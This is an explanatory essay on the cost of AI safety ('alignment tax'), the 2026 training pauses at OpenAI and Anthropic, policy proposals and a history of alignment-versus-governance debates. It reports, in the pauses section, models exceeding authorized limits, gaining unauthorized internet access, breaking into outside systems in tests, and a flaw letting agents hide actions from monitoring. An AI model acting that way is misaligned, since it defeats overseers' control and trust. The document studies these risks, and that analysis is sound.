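In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic delayed training and held back models because they weren't satisfied with the models' behavior or with the security around them. They mostly gave up time, and they chose most of these delays themselves. A company in a race needs a reason to delay. It may have promised to, its rivals may have agreed to do the same, a law may make the unsafe option more expensive, or it may be far enough ahead to accept the delay. Christiano's 2015 list of social solutions already included agreements, restrictions by states, and a careful project with a large lead.

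### What each source of willingness needs

A company can promise in advance to pay the alignment tax. The bicycle company's managers might announce that they will only use aligned assistants. The promise raises their willingness to pay only if they would lose something by breaking it. Otherwise they can withdraw it when the bill for an extra $300,000 arrives.

Employees can penalize a company for breaking its promises by leaving. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also uses recruits to put pressure on rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice persuaded them to join. After a few have done this, he writes, the other companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes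 this approach but warns that candidates who want to seem a good fit may name whichever practice Anthropic is proud of, giving rivals a false idea of what matters to recruits.

An agreement among rivals addresses the fear of being undercut, but it works only if enough of them join, each can check on the others, and the agreement is legal. Getting enough companies to join is hard if each one's promise depends on everyone else's. For example, if a company will slow down only when all four of its rivals do, and each rival has an independent 80 percent chance of agreeing, the chance that all four agree is only about 41 percent.

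A law can make a company willing to pay the tax even if it cares nothing about safety. The bicycle company's managers would pay $100,000 extra out of self-interest, $200,000 less than the tax. If a law fines companies for using misaligned assistants and inspectors catch one offender in ten, a $2 million fine makes up the difference, because the expected fine is $200,000. In general, a company pays when *T* ≤ *W* + *qF*, where *T* is the tax, *W* is what the company would pay without the law, *F* is the fine, and *q* is the chance of having to pay the fine.

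Lawsuits by victims work the same way, except that a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a 1 percent risk of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company's expected loss is at most $1 billion, so it has too little reason to be careful. Amodei and Mowshowitz both want to keep liability but don't think it is enough by itself.

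A developer that is six months ahead can spend five months on safety and still be first, provided that nobody steals its work or catches up faster than expected. It also has to prefer safety to a longer lead. The 2017 list *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead* shows why even a big lead may not be enough. It describes a team that could have a self-improving AI within a year if it were reckless. The team wants alarms that go off when the system thinks about something forbidden, but nobody designed the system for this kind of monitoring. Its thoughts may be too opaque for a program to classify, or its internal language may change faster than the tools can follow. Fixing this could take months of rebuilding, and the team can't know in advance how many such problems it will find.

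AI companies' actual leads are short by comparison. Amodei writes that the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another, and that their models are seldom more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

The best-known promise to accept an alignment tax was Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modeled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each higher level required stricter protections against theft and misuse. If a model became capable enough for a higher level before those protections were ready, the policy committed Anthropic to pause training or delay the model's release until they were, however long that took.

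The promise changed what Anthropic and its rivals did. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published safety frameworks with similar thresholds by May 2024. A year later, Anthropic turned on the next level of protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help somebody make a biological weapon. Following the policy took work and computing power, but it didn't require a pause because the protections were ready in time.

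The 2023 text already allowed Anthropic to loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rogue state being on course to cause a catastrophe. In the 2024 version, Anthropic added that it might lower its requirements if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without comparable safeguards, since Anthropic's contribution to the risk would then be small.

Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, made this sort of reasoning central. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company instead promised to publish plans for improving safety and reports on the risks of its models.

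When Anthropic announced the change, it said its thresholds had been hard to apply because tests could not prove a model either safe or dangerous. It also said that governments had not followed with rules for the whole industry, and that one company might be unable to meet the highest requirements, such as protecting a model from the best-equipped state spies. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that Anthropic wouldn't help anyone by stopping training while its competitors raced ahead.

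Chris Painter of METR, the nonprofit that later investigated the Hugging Face break-in, told *Time* that the change was a sign of how unprepared society was for the risks. Painter feared that without thresholds, the danger could rise gradually and never reach a point that sets off an alarm.

In a comment under StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Roger Dearnaley used a numerical example to argue against a company stopping alone. He imagined a company that sees an 80 percent chance of things going well if it builds advanced AI quickly, and a 60 percent chance if anyone else does. By those estimates, the company would make things worse by dropping out.

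That changes if stopping might persuade the others to slow down too. Suppose a general slowdown would raise the chance of a good outcome to 90 percent. Stopping alone is then worth the risk if it has at least a two-thirds chance of causing that slowdown. But if the company is only slightly safer than its rivals, with a 65 percent chance of a good outcome instead of 80, a one-in-six chance of causing the slowdown is enough. So the argument depends heavily on how much safer a company thinks it is. If two rivals each believe they are the safer one, both will race, although at least one of them is wrong.

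Kaplan's argument is reasonable for a company that is level with its competitors, since pausing might only give them the lead. It is a weaker defense of the new wording, because Anthropic itself decides whether its lead is significant. Outsiders could have noticed a breach of the 2023 promise by comparing a model's test results with its safeguards. Now they also have to judge how far ahead Anthropic is, which requires knowing about its rivals' unreleased models.

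The revision also shows the limits of any promise a company makes to itself. No court would have enforced the 2023 version, so Anthropic only had to bear as much of the alignment tax as it was willing to when it had to act on the promise, and by 2026 that was less than it had promised.

In June 2026, Anthropic made a different kind of promise. Lawfare quotes the company as saying it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if the other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, calls this a pledge Anthropic would never have to keep, because one of those developers would always refuse. That may be too cynical, since a conditional promise also gives rivals reason to expect that they wouldn't be slowing down alone. But Anthropic doesn't have to give up anything until other developers act.

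Anthropic's behavior didn't closely follow its promises. In February it dropped its promise to pause, and in the same month it began one of the delays that set it back most. Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June, and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI first paused training after the Hugging Face break-in in July. On August 18 it announced that it had stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks, specifically the training that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until August 28. Anthropic had found that its own models had broken into outside organizations during tests. At the end of August it said that for several weeks it had paused its higher-risk training environments, which are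 simulated settings where a model practices tasks such as finding weaknesses in software.

In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in the software, including one in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI fixed the flaws, barred internet access and resumed training on October 1. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

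OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within what people had authorized it to do (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

This is the clearest case of a company giving something up for intent alignment. Better containment won't fix a model that exceeds its instructions, although such a model could also be misunderstanding them. The September pause was mainly for containment. A company can find and close a hole in its network within two weeks, but changing a model's aims and finding out whether the change worked may take much longer.

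On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay. The company wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model's weights (the adjustable values that training produces), and would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety and related work, and that more than 100 other employees would follow. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic also held back the general release of new advanced models.

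### What a pause costs

One way to measure what is lost in a pause is by the progress that normally happens in that time. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, two weeks of progress is 14 × 2/52, or about half a point. That is about 3 percent of the 17-point difference between OpenAI's GPT-5, which scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra, which scored 167 in September 2026.

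| Pause | What stopped | Length | Progress at 14 points a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare models for release | 2 weeks | 0.5 points |
| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models | 11 days | 0.4 points |
| Anthropic, November to January | Pretraining of its next model | At least 6 weeks | At least 1.6 points |

These figures assume that all progress stops during a pause and then resumes at the old speed. OpenAI's August pause covered only some of its training, so its researchers could still work on other things and may have lost less than half a point. But a company can lose more than the time it paused, for example if a delayed run makes it miss the date when a large customer chooses a supplier.

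Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimates that Anthropic's delay will push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two or three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). His estimate comes from a model of how AI research speeds up, and he thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay's effect. At 14 points a year, two or three days is about a tenth of a point instead of 1.6. The figures differ mainly because Anthropic's research didn't stop. A team that spends six weeks improving its methods can train a better model in January than it could have trained in November. Amodei concedes that smaller-scale research will make up for part of the delay, but by no means all of it.

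Both estimates can be useful because they measure different delays. The next model may reach Anthropic's customers six weeks late, and the company bears that cost. The rest of the world gains only the time this adds before AI becomes dangerous, which is less than a week if Lifland is right.

Anthropic's other experiment may achieve more for what it gives up. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research that makes future models more capable. Lifland estimates that if the company did this throughout the period when AI is taking over AI research, full automation of that research would arrive about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. The wait has a larger effect because it applies to each new model and slows the use of one model to build the next. Lifland's estimates come from one forecasting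 model and are very uncertain, so the ratio between them is more useful than any single figure.

Each day of delay also means more lost progress as AI development speeds up. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. At double the speed, a six-week pause loses as much progress as a twelve-week pause would have before. Companies that accepted short delays in 2026 might therefore refuse the same delays in 2027.

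A company that holds back a finished model loses sales but can still use the model in its own research, unless it restricts that too. So keeping Mythos off the market for four months probably slowed Anthropic's progress much less than a four-month halt in training would have, and it also did less to slow the race.

Investors did not seem to treat Anthropic's delay as a serious loss. The company had listed its shares on November 19, and they rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. This is weak evidence, because funds that track certain share indexes had to buy the stock that day. Tech Trenches also notes that current products had arrived on schedule, with new versions of two models on November 9. The delay affects what Anthropic can sell later, and investors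 already knew about it.

They knew because Anthropic had listed the delay among the risks in the prospectus for its share sale in October. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day when pretraining starts, but accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That risk also makes the prospectus better evidence than the essay. But the prospectus doesn't show whether Anthropic used the time for safety, or whether it would have been busy with other work on its models anyway, as a commenter under StanislavKrym's post suspected.

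### Asking rivals to pay too

Companies that slow down alone keep asking others to join them. In July 2026, Amodei and other leading figures in the industry signed a short letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to The Decoder, they argued that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then outrun people's ability to control them, and that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down on its own. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a pause, rather than asking for a pause itself, because the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

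In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and said he now wanted companies to slow down. His reasons included the Hugging Face break-in and the fact that AI had been speeding up its own development since the summer. He thought that within 6 to 12 months, a similar swarm of more capable agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He had rejected earlier calls for a pause because, he argued, models in 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI, so the extra time would have been of little use. He believed that another year or two of alignment work could now greatly reduce the risk, because researchers could study current models.

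His plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and the governments of those countries would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for anyone else.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed about the pace and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted that Amodei was right. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns. That is an argument for letting each company decide how much delay to accept for safety, but it is less persuasive because one company's delay doesn't protect people from another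 company's models.

Evaluators matter because they can check whether companies keep an agreement. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes. An evaluator who can find a hidden flaw could presumably also find out whether a company has started a training run it promised to delay. Evaluators would need continuing access to do this, and permission to tell the company's rivals what they found.

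Antitrust law is another obstacle. Courts often treat competitors who agree to produce less as a cartel, and an agreement to delay new AI models looks much the same. Amodei acknowledged that some useful coordination was legally difficult and would need government support. Lawfare argues that the US authorities could help without a new law by announcing that they would judge safety research under the "rule of reason". Under this rule, courts weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, rather than condemning it automatically as they do price-fixing. This guidance would make it safer to share research, but companies might still hesitate to agree on a joint pause.

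By late November, OpenAI was also complaining about having to act alone. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its September pause had come at a "real competitive cost", and that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards. In a statement on the same day as Amodei's second essay, OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human intelligence. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before moving past each limit.

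OpenAI suggested setting the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and promised to publish its own figures. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture the gains from longer reasoning. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the proposal also doesn't specify who would check compliance or what the penalty would be for breaking the limits. A company that suspected its rivals of cheating would therefore have the same reason to cheat as before.

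### What the White House would accept

On September 29, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, so *F* in the formula for fines is zero. The accord could still make companies more willing to accept the alignment tax if the auditors publish what they find, because a company that neglects safety might then lose customers or staff.

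On the same day, Trump also promised never to "stifle" AI, a few days after saying that the United States would not put on the brakes. Yet his administration had stopped particular models earlier in the year. According to Fortune, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted versions.

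Those restrictions made companies hold back models whether or not they were willing. But Fortune adds that the government acted with few rules and little transparency, which weakens the effect on alignment. If a company knows that a model will get permission once it passes a certain test, it has a reason to spend money on passing. If it can't tell what officials want, it may do better to spend the money on lobbying.

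A predictable rule that applies to every company also protects a careful company's position. Suppose company A is 30 days ahead of company B, and a safety check delays a company by 75 days. If only A does the check, it ends up 45 days behind. If a law requires both to do it, A is still 30 days ahead, and neither has to trust the other. So a company might lobby for a law requiring a check that it would never do alone.

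Amodei proposed such a law in November. It would apply only to frontier companies, require tests and embedded evaluators, and let the government block dangerous training as well as releases. After finishing a much more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one, except for safety work. He had concluded that self-regulation was not enough because one company that refused could endanger the public. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he described Anthropic's own steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

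The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that heavier regulation would entrench Anthropic and undermine its competitors. Exempting smaller companies answers part of this objection. However, a waiting period tends to keep companies in their current order, as the example of companies A and B shows, which benefits a company near the front. Amodei's motives are a good reason to let somebody else write the rule's details, but they don't determine whether the rule would make AI safer.

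Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. He supports the wait as a first step but wants it to be longer. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks making them that small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an agreement with China. If the negotiations failed, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing.

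Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Their disagreement is partly about how long alignment will take. If it takes another year or two, as Amodei hopes, American companies could use their lead to absorb much of the delay, provided a law made them all slow down. If it takes ten years, no American law could secure enough time without China's cooperation.

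## Who should work on what: how the advice changed, 2019 to 2026

The disagreement between Amodei and Lifland mixes a technical question with a political one. In 2019 the two looked easier to separate. Christiano's tree implied that technical researchers should lower the alignment tax, while people in policy should make developers and governments more willing to accept it and should also prepare society for AI's other effects.

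Neither group has to wait for the other to finish. A cheaper aligned assistant is useful even if the bicycle makers never reach an agreement, because some cautious companies will buy it at the lower price. Negotiators can also start before anybody knows the final price.

As in 2015, Christiano thought strength on one side could make up for weakness on the other. He told AI Impacts in August 2019 that several things, which he called "saving throws", might each prevent a disaster. There might be no serious problem, or developers might cope with it as it arose. Researchers might solve it on paper in advance, and he put the chance of that at one in three or higher. If they didn't, people might decline to build AI that would destroy everything they value.

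He also saw that technical work and governance could fail together, because a society that is bad at solving the problem is probably bad at coordinating too. If each had a 50 percent chance of failing, independently of the other, both would fail a quarter of the time. If they always failed together, having both would be no better than having one.

This argument doesn't show that people can work on alignment and governance separately, even if they are different problems. An inspector can't enforce a rule that requires aligned assistants until somebody invents a test for alignment. And even if the two groups never needed to speak to each other, a student choosing between them would still have to know how large each problem is, how much one more person could do about it, and how many people are already working on it.

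Christiano made a rough estimate of this kind for alignment, guessing that failing to align AI would reduce the future's expected value by 10 percent and that understanding the problem really well might cut this loss to 5 percent. So few people worked on alignment that one more could easily contribute a thousandth of the improvement, or one part in 20,000 of the future's value. He said he had made these numbers up. They support hiring more alignment researchers, but he gave no matching figure for policy, so they don't show that the next person should work on alignment rather than policy.

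Technical research would also help by finding out whether the problem is real. Christiano thought people would be less likely to build unaligned AI if the case against it was clear, especially if there was a good argument that trial and error wouldn't work. So the research can make people more willing to accept the alignment tax even when it fails to lower it.

### Shah's reasons for working on one person and one system

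In December 2020 Shah gave four reasons for working on the alignment of a single AI system with a single person:

- It is a crisp technical problem that researchers can work on in advance. They train a system in some environment and want to be sure that the result isn't trying to hurt them.
- It depends little on politics. Nobody has to predict what governments will do or how people's attitudes to AI will change.
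- A solution would help with problems that involve many people, as in his example of an AI that aims at fairness.
- Governments, courts, the police and antitrust authorities seem better placed than technical researchers to handle the rest, and Shah had a huge comparative advantage at technical work.

Because the problem is crisp and doesn't depend on politics, researchers can make progress on it by themselves. That doesn't make it the most important problem, since many crisp problems in mathematics hardly matter to anyone but mathematicians. How much good a solution does can also depend on politics. In the threshold model, for example, a governance campaign changed how much each cut in the alignment tax achieved.

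Comparative advantage is a good reason for Shah to do technical work, but the best choice for someone else depends on their skills. Suppose a machine-learning researcher would reduce the risk by 10 units a year in a laboratory or 4 in government, and a lawyer by 1 in a laboratory or 3 in government. The researcher is better at both jobs, but together they reduce the risk most, by 13 units a year, if the researcher works in the laboratory and the lawyer in government. A student who could still train for either career can't use this comparison to choose between them.

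Shah was very supportive of other people working on problems that involve many parties. He expected Critch to disagree most about leaving those problems to existing institutions, and wasn't sure why.

### Critch's case against more alignment research

In their June 2020 paper on delegation, Critch and Krueger had declined to rank their 29 research directions. That November Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, gave ten existing research areas marks out of ten for how much they help to prevent human extinction or something comparably bad. He also marked how neglected each area was, and how neglected he expected it to be by 2030. He called the marks entirely subjective. Seven of the areas were:

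| Research area | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect expected in 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learning what people prefer | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Reliability in unfamiliar conditions | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Theory of agents and their decisions | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Fairness | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Algorithms for group decisions | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Making the reasoning of AI systems understandable | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability | 8 | 7 | 5 |

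The low mark for learning preferences challenged people like Christiano, whose research was largely about that. Critch argued that companies would do this work anyway, because they need to know what customers will buy and which advertisements they will click on. He argued similarly that better alignment methods in general would let companies release powerful systems sooner, leaving governments less time to agree on treaties about them.

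In 2011, after months of thinking about a presentation by the computer scientist Andrew Ng, Critch concluded that deep learning would probably take off and that making it safe would require a lot of alignment work. AI researchers told him it was too soon to think about that. In 2020 he had the same worry about alignment. He expected it to take off, but alignment researchers thought it was too soon to plan for a world full of aligned systems.

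He expected such a world to be hard to govern. Developers would sell aligned AI widely, society would become too complicated and fast for people to follow, and people would need algorithms to hold other algorithms to account. He thought this would need research on group decisions and accountability, which companies had less reason to fund.

Critch also wanted technical researchers to help governments directly, by working out in advance how companies could meet the demands the public would make over the next 10 to 30 years. A company can dismiss a demand as impossible more easily when the necessary methods are ten years away than when they are one year away. In Christiano's tree, getting the tax paid is a matter of persuasion and coordination, but Critch saw some of that work as computer science.

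Koen Holtman, who once worked for a medical equipment company, replied that better oversight often needs no new science. Regulators already require such companies to document every step of development, and can keep a product off the market if they think the process wasn't good enough. They could treat AI developers the same way. This is a good reason for policy people not to wait for researchers, although an inspector couldn't tell from even perfect records whether a model has a hidden aim.

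### What Christiano replied

Christiano thought Critch had overlooked the ordinary argument for alignment research. AI systems might be trying to do things nobody wants, which could be very bad if they are much more competent than people. That outcome becomes less likely if researchers give developers better control over what their systems are trying to do. Christiano asked which step Critch rejected.

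Part of the answer depended on how companies decide when to release a product. Christiano suspected that Critch was imagining companies releasing a product once it meets a fixed standard of reliability. In that case, research that makes systems more reliable only brings the release forward. Christiano thought it more plausible that companies weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed.

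Suppose a system's reliability and speed both start at zero and improve by one point a year. A company that waits for a reliability of 5 releases the system after five years. If research makes reliability improve by 1.5 points a year instead, the company releases it after three years and four months, still with a reliability of 5. Another company waits until reliability and speed add up to 10. Without the research, it also releases after five years, with 5 points of each. With the research, it releases after four years, with 6 points of reliability and 4 of speed, so the public gets a safer system but gets it a year sooner.

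Critch confirmed that he was assuming something close to the fixed standard. He thought reliability mattered so much more than anything else in real decisions that treating it as the only factor was roughly correct.

His assumption works best for faults that a company can see. Customers notice if an assistant orders the wrong wheels, so a company can delay its release until it makes few enough mistakes. An assistant with a bad aim may pass the same tests and go on sale without meeting any standard for alignment. A commenter called Nisan said he would believe Critch if a product that passed a company's internal review, and didn't immediately lead to lawsuits, was sure to be aligned enough not to end the world. Nisan didn't think alignment was that easy.

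Later events partly support Critch. Companies adopted training on human feedback without needing to be persuaded, largely because it made their products better. But after six years of strong commercial incentives, GPT-6.1 Astra still did not reliably stay within its authority, and the problem may get harder as models become more capable.

Shah agreed that the incentives were strong. In AI Impacts' 2019 interview, *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, he gave a roughly 90 percent chance that AI would not cause extinction by working against people, even without extra effort from those most concerned about the long-term future. He expected AI to develop gradually and researchers to fix the problems they found. He cited the amount of fairness research that followed once people noticed that AI systems were unfair. The remaining risk of about 10 percent is still large enough to justify a lot of work.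 When he reviewed Critch's post, he thought they might agree about incentives and differ mainly about governance, where he was much more optimistic.

Christiano was also fairly optimistic about institutions. He thought that once people could align one AI system with one person, companies and governments could use similar methods to get AI that serves them. People's AI systems could also deal with one another in markets and democracies. He considered improving institutions one of the most important things anybody could do, but he didn't think computer scientists were the best people to do it.

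Critch did not think giving everybody a loyal and powerful assistant would make society healthier. He wanted developers to build systems that fit into society from the start, meaning that outsiders can see what a system is doing and check that it is fair. Otherwise, he expected fights over transparency and fairness to add to the risk. By 2021 he thought humanity was more likely to fail through problems like these than through systems misaligned with their users or creators.

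### Companies that nobody can stop

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) gave an example in which companies automate their managers' jobs and those that refuse fall behind. The automated companies trade with one another faster than regulators can follow. They sell people wonderful goods at very low prices, so nobody can show a court that they are doing harm. Eventually they use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need to survive. In another version, software replaces the engineers before the managers, with the same result. Critch concluded that aligning or shutting down one company might not be enough, because competition would push others into its place.

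Christiano asked why an aligned company couldn't do equally well, since it could automate just as much, join the same network of trade, and still use its resources as its shareholders wished. This is a strong objection to the story as Critch told it, because Critch described the companies' real objectives as opaque products of training, which means their AI was misaligned in the ordinary sense.

But aligned companies could still cause a similar disaster. Suppose 1,000 companies each belong to a different thousandth of the population. Each company can earn $1 million by using up water worth $5 million to the public. Its owners bear only a thousandth of that loss, or $5,000, so they tell their aligned assistant to go ahead. If all the companies do this, each group of owners gains $1 million and loses $5 million.

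Governments already have laws for problems of this kind. Whether technical researchers should work on these problems depends on whether the laws can keep up with companies that use machines to make decisions much faster than people can. Christiano expected governments to have aligned AI to help them, while Critch thought they would need new kinds of rules and new ways to enforce them. Christiano's answer may be enough if governments buy capable AI as quickly as companies do, but governments can take years to buy ordinary software, which is a reason to worry that they won't.

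In his 2021 post, Critch called the two kinds of work complementary, and arguably both necessary. That is easier to defend than his earlier claim that contributions to alignment were generally unhelpful. He now mainly wanted more technical attention to problems involving many parties. Kosoy had listed four factors for deciding how much attention they should get, but nobody had good figures for any of them: how fast work on each kind of problem would progress by default, how hard each is, whether one has to be solved before the other, and how bad life would be for everyone else if AI obeyed only a small elite.

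### Slowing down becomes an option

Most of this argument assumed that developers would build powerful AI at close to full speed. In December 2022 Katja Grace, the founder of AI Impacts, argued that people worried about AI should seriously consider slowing its development. Many of them had dismissed the idea as impossible without examining it much.

She answered that people had held back other technologies that somebody stood to gain from, such as human cloning, genetic modification of humans, nuclear power and geoengineering (deliberate changes to the climate). She also questioned whether competition made racing rational. In an ordinary arms race, a country is better off with the weapon than without it. But if the AI is likely to kill everybody, the winner would probably die too, so even a selfish country that understood this would not want to race.

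Grace's argument changed the estimate of how large an alignment tax societies would accept, but not the estimate of the tax itself. Her examples are the kind of historical evidence that Christiano's 2015 thresholds lacked. They suggest that societies can sometimes refuse a large benefit for decades without a world government forcing them to. However, a country that bans human cloning doesn't risk a neighbor gaining a decisive military lead within a year, and in many places nuclear power had substitutes that cost about the same or less. Her examples are therefore strong evidence that restraint is possible, but weaker evidence that states would accept a tenfold tax on AI.

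Krueger (2023), in *Sociotechnical AI safety*, was less hopeful about how much developers would voluntarily sacrifice for safety. He argued that safety from extinction is a common good, so nobody has enough reason to invest in it. He imagined a system that could make its owner a billion dollars but had a one in a million chance of killing everyone. The owner's risk of death would be about the same as from driving a few hundred miles, which most people do for much less than a billion dollars. But with about eight billion people alive, the expected number of deaths would be 8,000. If developers released a million such systems, the chance that at least one killed everyone would be about 63 percent.

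Krueger also thought people underestimated the tax. An organization may take weeks to discuss its results and decide, while an AI could decide in milliseconds, so keeping humans involved would cause huge delays as AI took over more of the work. He hated the term "alignment tax" because it suggests that a developer can pay it and then have an aligned system. He argued that researchers who report a negative tax leave out much of the work needed to know that a system is safe.

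Krueger also did not assume that progress on alignment would always help. A badly misaligned system isn't useful, so nobody wants to release it. As alignment improves, the system becomes useful before it becomes trustworthy, and its owner then has an enormous incentive to release it. Krueger called this the "ditch of danger". If he is right, halving the alignment tax could increase the risk for a while, which is another reason to have rules in place before systems become useful.

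He wanted far more technical work that supports governance, and thought humanity might have to do without AI to a significant extent for a long time. Compared with the 2019 picture, he thought the alignment tax was higher and that developers would bear less without outside pressure.

MIRI, which had spent most of its history on technical research, drew the more drastic conclusion that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. In January 2024 its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that the institute would put policy first, public communication second and research third. Its main aim was now an international agreement to halt progress toward AI smarter than humans.

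The change came mostly from how much time seemed to be left, not from a sudden loss of faith in easy solutions. Christiano had already noted in 2019 that MIRI saw little chance of solving the problem on paper in advance, while he put the chance at one in three or more. If the alignment tax will still be too high for developers to accept when powerful AI arrives, governance can help only by preventing the unaligned system. Someone who shares Christiano's 2019 estimate has much less reason to copy MIRI, because a one in three chance of success justifies a great deal of research.

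### Knowing what the tax is

Carlsmith proposed a broader division of the work in March 2025, in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*. He wanted people to improve three abilities: building more capable AI safely (safety progress), tracking and forecasting how dangerous a given development would be (risk evaluation), and holding back development when safety requires it (capability restraint).

In Christiano's terms, safety progress lowers the tax and capability restraint makes it possible to pay. Risk evaluation fills a gap in the threshold model, which assumes that developers know how large the tax is. Suppose a company is willing to spend 30 percent extra on alignment and needs to spend 25 percent, but concludes from its tests that 10 percent is enough. It spends 10 percent and releases a dangerous system, although it would have spent 25 percent if it had known. A better test would have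 prevented this, while cheaper alignment methods or more willingness to pay might not have.

Risk evaluation also fits the old division between technical and policy work least well. Building the tests is technical work, but the results may matter most to a regulator or a rival company. Finding out how to detect a hidden aim, for example, may help an international agreement as much as a diplomat's work does. Christiano's remark about clear evidence and Critch's advice to prepare for public demands both pointed to this kind of work.

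Carlsmith's scheme is meant for people who are uncertain about the size of the tax and about people's willingness to bear it, so he did not need a new estimate of either. A little restraint will be enough if alignment turns out to be easy. If it is hard, risk evaluation should show this early enough for people to stop.

### Plans for different amounts of political will

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research made willingness the starting point in October 2025. His plans for dealing with misaligned AI differ in how much will there is to act on the risk:

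| Plan | Who is willing to act | What that provides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Major governments, through a strong international agreement | Perhaps ten years of slower progress, with huge investment in safety |
| B | The US government, which makes a longer American lead a top priority | One to three years |
| C | The leading company, without much government help | Most of its lead, which may be only months |
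| D | A small group of employees at a company that isn't very concerned | Whatever 10 to 30 people can get done |

He added a plan E for a world with hardly any willingness at all.

Which technical research is best depends on which of these scenarios happens. With ten years, researchers could try to develop a new kind of AI that people understand, even if it starts out far behind, but with six months they would have to improve the methods they already have. Employees under plan D need measures that demand so little that an indifferent company won't object, such as a monitor that uses 1 percent of the company's computing power. A method with a 30 percent alignment tax could be excellent under plan B but useless to these employees.

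So technical researchers need at least a forecast from governance researchers. Greenblatt's plans replace Christiano's single target, a gap of around 10 percent, with several targets. A researcher who expects plan D can still work on something that would be practical only under plan B, but should know that it may never be used.

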